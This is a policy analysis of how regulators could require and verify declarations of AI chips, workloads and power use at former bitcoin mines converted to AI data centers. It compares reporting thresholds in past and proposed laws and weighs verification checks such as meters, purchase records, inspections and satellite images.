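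Mines would also have to file a declaration, with a zero in the accelerator field. If only AI sites had to file, a missing declaration could mean either that the site was still a mine or that its new tenant hadn't filed.

### Training and inference use the same chips

A hardware list can't show whether chips are used for training or inference. The operator could also declare their use, but that information can quickly go out of date. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the 36,000 H100s in Hall B could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days, enough for a training run of the size that developers had to report under a 2023 US order. An operator making annual declarations could truthfully declare "inference" every January and still complete such a run in between.

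Regulators could instead ask for reports on workloads over time. The basic measure would be the share of accelerator-hours that went to training:

training share = accelerator-hours spent on training ÷ accelerator-hours available

Suppose 20,000 of the 36,000 chips train a model for 30 days of a 90-day quarter. The run uses 14.4 million of the 77.8 million available chip-hours, or about 19%, but at the same speed it would total about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the level at which the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. A workload report should therefore give the size of the largest single run as well as the average.

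Such reports are harder to verify than a hardware list, since an inspector can count chips but can't see what they computed last month. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, at the point where the data center connects to the internet. Inspectors could later use this record to test the operator's account of what the chips did. The method doesn't cover undeclared chips, so it needs an accurate hardware list. Inspectors could also use fast power meters to challenge a claim that a hall only does inference, although an operator can hide the regular power swings of training by smoothing the load.

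Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how the chips are used. For converted mines, the best arrangement is probably to require a hardware declaration from every large site and workload reports only from sites big enough to train a leading model. A site's stated purpose is useful mainly before the hardware arrives and can be counted.

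### When to report

Texas's mining register, ERCOT and the draft federal standards each require operators to report some changes, but none clearly covers a switch from mining to AI that leaves a site's power use unchanged. A declaration would need four triggers for updates.

1. **Connection.** The developer states the planned use, building by building, and the authority marks every figure as planned.
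2. **Energization.** The operator replaces the plans with a count of the machines installed.
3. **Once a year.** The operator confirms or corrects the whole record, even if nothing has changed.
4. **Change of use.** The operator reports within 30 days when one kind of machine replaces another, whether or not the site's megawatts change.

The fourth trigger is the most important for converted mines and needs a numerical threshold, or companies will argue about what counts as a change. The threshold could be a shift of 5 MW, or of 10% of a building's critical IT load if that is less. It should also apply when new accelerators replace old ones.

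An annual report alone would be too slow. Core Scientific billed for 225 MW of AI capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and 395 MW in the second. If the extra 170 MW all went to GB200 racks, the company's sites gained roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents in about three months.

### Who should report

At Denton, Core Scientific runs the buildings, CoreWeave owns the chips and OpenAI is probably the user, so no single company there can reliably fill in the whole form.

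The landlord should start the record, because it is the utility's customer and knows the buildings, the meters and when each hall received power. The chip owner should then add the chip models, quantities and network under the same site number. It could file directly with the authority so the landlord doesn't see the details. The main user, the customer with the most accelerator-hours in the period, would answer any questions about workloads.

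If the form is split, one company might file its part and another might not. The authority could prevent this by forbidding the landlord to energize a tenant's hall until the chip owner has filed. It could also compare the two parts. If a landlord reports supplying 260 MW of critical IT load and the tenant lists servers rated at 150 MW in total, at least one of them has made a mistake or left something out.

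The main user is the hardest entry to confirm, because cloud companies can resell capacity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest auditing how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer, a method they rate as moderately effective. They have less confidence in comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business. That comparison would reveal little about a company such as OpenAI, which both trains models and sells access to them.

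### Reporting thresholds from 100,000 chips to 16

The US government briefly required reporting of large AI clusters. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024.

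In September 2024, BIS proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of clusters they had acquired and those they planned to acquire in the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters, which resembles the zero entry that mines would need. President Trump repealed the order that the rules were meant to carry out in January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

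Both texts set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, noted that the order covered networks faster than 100 Gbit/s and the proposal only those faster than 300 Gbit/s. An AI hall with a modern training network would exceed both network limits, so whether a converted mine had to report would depend mainly on its computing speed. The proposal doesn't specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations, and that choice determines whether a site of ordinary size must report. A 100 MW site with 60,000 H100s reaches about 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the threshold, but 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Riot's first 25 MW at Rockdale would be well below the threshold by either count if AMD's chips are about as efficient as H100s.

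The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require governments to declare every set of AI chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to be declared. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and wait for approval.

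| Proposal | Threshold | Roughly, in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023) | 10^20 operations per second, network above 100 Gbit/s | 51,000 at 8 bits, 101,000 at 16 bits | Repealed in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | The same speed, network above 300 Gbit/s | The same | The order behind it was repealed |
| Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory | 16 | Proposal |
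| Senate bill S.5054 (2026) | 25 MW, whatever the chips | About 15,000 if all AI | Bill |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, their limit for a training run. They expect that authorities could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but would have great difficulty below 100. But in Rahman's simulation, two groups of 16 H100s at different addresses, costing $1.6 million in total, could pass 10^24 operations within two years. Rahman proposes limiting memory as well as speed. A memory limit would not catch the two groups of H100s, but it would catch some of the larger schemes in the simulation, such as groups of 50 older A100 chips, which have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

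Splitting a cluster to stay under a reporting threshold is less of a problem at a former mine, where the chips share an address and a grid connection. But under the Commerce proposal, an operator could still have built two halls with no fast link between them and measured each against the threshold separately. A declaration that lists every building on the site and counts them together avoids this. For a national register of converted mines, a threshold in megawatts of grid capacity also seems more practical than a threshold of 16 chips, because the utility can list every site that has to file.

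Congress considered several disclosure bills in 2026. One of them, *H.R. 8488* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a broad hardware list and covers retrofitted sites, leased sites and parts of buildings, so it would include an AI hall inside a mine. However, it puts training and inference in one class, and developers would make their disclosures before building, when they can only describe plans.

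King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* identifies S.5054 as the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which would apply to data centers of 25 MW or more. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, operators would file 180 days before startup and then every year, reporting monthly electricity use, water use, emissions and details of backup power. These filings would give regulators a good record of what each site consumes, but wouldn't show which chips account for it. The same is true of the resource consumption survey that a July House bill would order (AIP, *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026*, 2026).

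### What each check can refute

Each check can show that particular statements in a declaration are false, but no single check can confirm the whole declaration. A false statement that passes one check may fail another.

| Check | Claim it could refute | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power compared with declared hardware | "These are all the servers", if the power draw is too high for them | Newer chips declared as older ones |
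| Purchase and delivery records | "We received only 10,000 chips" | Forged documents, resold chips |
| A meter on each building | "The AI hall isn't running yet" | Chips that are installed but switched off |
| Site inspection | "This hall contains only mining machines" | Changes after the visit |
| Satellite images of cooling equipment | "Nothing has changed since 2024" | Small retrofits, cloud servers in place of AI |

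#### Power and meters

The power check compares the highest reading with what the declared servers could draw. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that a server with eight accelerators averages 7.3 kW and peaks at 8.5 kW, before cooling and conversion losses. NVIDIA's rating for its H100 server is higher, at 10.2 kW. For Hall B's 4,500 servers, this gives:

- expected average: 4,500 × 7.3 kW ≈ 33 MW
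- expected peak: 4,500 × 8.5 kW ≈ 38 MW
- rated maximum: 4,500 × 10.2 kW ≈ 46 MW

If a meter on the computers' power supply reads 55 MW, the declaration is wrong. A reading of 46 MW is within the declared servers' rated maximum, but 5,400 servers at their expected peak would draw the same amount, so an inspector who accepted it could miss 900 servers, or 7,200 chips. A low reading is even weaker evidence, because servers may be idle and operators typically contract for the theoretical maximum.

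The operator could also declare GB200 racks as H100 servers. The site would then have about 1.8 times the declared AI capacity at the same power. The inspector would need to check invoices or look at the machines to discover this.

#### Purchase records

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor would trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data center, through contracts, shipping documents and the warehouse's receiving logs. They wrote about exports and consider the method weak on its own because companies can forge documents or hide behind intermediaries. Tracing should be somewhat easier at a US site whose tenant buys directly from NVIDIA or a large server company, but resellers make it harder.

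Sales records show who owns chips better than they show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But a company with a dozen data centers could have put its chips in any of them. The declaration would state how many chips are at each site, and the authority could check that the total across a company's sites matches the number it bought.

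#### Inspections

An inspector can visit the hall and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the declared list. The sample can be quite small. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance of noticing with a sample of *n* chips is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 entries at random from the list has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. To find undeclared chips, the inspector has to choose racks at random from the floor plan and check whether everything in them is on the list.

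Inspectors may be shown fake equipment. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They advise inspectors to test that the machines work. Metering the building's power would also help, because dummy servers draw almost no power.

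Video tours cost less, and the auditor can guard against faked footage by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Some methods proposed for exported chips are less useful here. For example, measuring how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server can suggest that it is in Texas rather than Asia, but would be less reliable for showing which hall it is in.

#### Satellite images

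A 10 MW AI facility can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite federal figures showing that 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with many towers is therefore unusual. At 1 MW, a facility's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

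Images of a known mine are most useful when compared across dates. New chillers beside an old mining hall would contradict a claim that nothing had changed, and a hall with no visible cooling equipment is unlikely to be running 50 MW of AI servers. However, some mines also use liquid cooling, and images can't distinguish AI from cloud computing. Permits for backup generators are another outside record with the same limitation.

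### Objections

Companies will object first to revealing trade secrets. The number and model of a company's chips can reveal a lot about its plans, and in the EIA case the judge treated the disclosure of proprietary information as a real harm. This is a good reason to keep most of the record confidential, but not to avoid collecting it. The Commerce proposal would have protected all responses under the Defense Production Act, which bars publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. An authority could publish each site's megawatts by use and withhold the chip models, serial numbers and names of users. Some of the megawatt figures are already public, since landlords announce their AI leases in megawatts and Epoch AI estimates the size of Denton from satellite images.

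Outside researchers have found many of the conversions known today, but they can't find an agency's mistakes if only that agency can see the chip counts.

Site security is a stronger objection to publication. A map of each hall's contents and network would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service, as would the agency's database. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The authority could hold serial numbers separately from floor plans, or leave them with the chip owner until an inspection. S.5054 would exempt some data centers on national security grounds. Exempting sites from publication makes sense, but any site exempt from filing would be missing from the totals.

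Filing should take little work, because operators already need an inventory to maintain their servers, and some landlords probably already meter each tenant. EIA expects its proposed data center survey to take nearly nine hours per response. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or at least 330 hours each, but much of that time would have gone to answering questions about AI models and their safety tests.

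Inspections are the expensive part of checking a declaration. Avellar and Grunewald write that even the $450 million requested for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year wouldn't fully close its resource gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. An authority with a small staff could first inspect the sites where the power readings don't match the declaration.

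A miner might deliberately overstate its AI capacity to impress investors, and an AI company might understate its own to stay below a legal limit. Under the 2024 proposal, violators would have faced a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The fine is trivial, less than two days' rent for one megawatt at the price of Riot's Corsicana lease. S.5054's penalty for knowing violations is up to $100,000 a day, which could reach $36.5 million a year, or about the annual rent for 18 MW. A large company might still accept that, so the threat of prison for the person who signs the declaration is probably a better deterrent.

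Checking declared sites also can't reveal undeclared ones. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Undeclared former mines are easier to find, because the utility can list every large connection and the authority can ask about each one that has no declaration.

### Three difficult sites

**A half-converted mine.** Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site moves another 10 MW of AI servers into Hall A and removes a quarter of the mining machines. The total power draw of both the site and Hall A stays the same. An honest owner would report the change within 30 days, because more than 5 MW has switched from mining to AI.

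If the owner doesn't disclose the AI servers, comparing Hall A's power with its declared hardware won't reveal them, because the hall still draws 40 MW. But during an electricity price spike, its load would fall to about 10 MW instead of almost zero. The mine's payment records would also show only about three quarters of the bitcoin income expected from the 7,200 declared machines, which should produce about 1.8 million terahashes per second in total, at 255 each. Either discrepancy would justify an inspection, and the inspector would find the AI servers within minutes.

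Scher and colleagues' draft would discourage this kind of site, because it calls for governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. They acknowledge that this separation isn't strictly necessary. At a former mine, separate buildings with separate meters would achieve much the same thing.

Hyperscale Data's Michigan site was idle in September 2026. Mining had ended, and the signed 20 MW AI lease had not yet started. A count based on leases would include 20 MW of AI there, while a list of mines might still include the site as a mine.

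The declaration would show zero mining machines in use, zero accelerators and 20 MW of planned AI capacity. The authority shouldn't count the 20 MW until the tenant reports installed chips. A meter reading near zero would support the claim that nothing was running, but chips can sit in a hall for weeks before anyone switches them on. The declaration should therefore cover chips on the site as well as chips in use. Scher and colleagues count even broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

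Suppose Hall B runs inference by day and trains models at night. Its hardware entry stays correct all year and shows whether the site is a mine, a cloud data center or an AI data center. A purpose entry of either "training" or "inference" would be wrong for part of every day. If each switch counted as a change of use, the operator would have to file more than 700 reports a year.

A quarterly workload report solves the paperwork problem, and a duty to announce very large training runs in advance, as in the Commerce proposal, would cover the cases regulators care about most. An independent fast meter could test a claim that the hall had done only inference, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates that test. The meter would be less useful if the operator declared both training and inference, because detecting a training rhythm at night would only confirm the declaration. To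 check the size of the runs, the authority would need the chip owner's logs and some way to test them, such as recorded network traffic or a rerun of part of the declared work.
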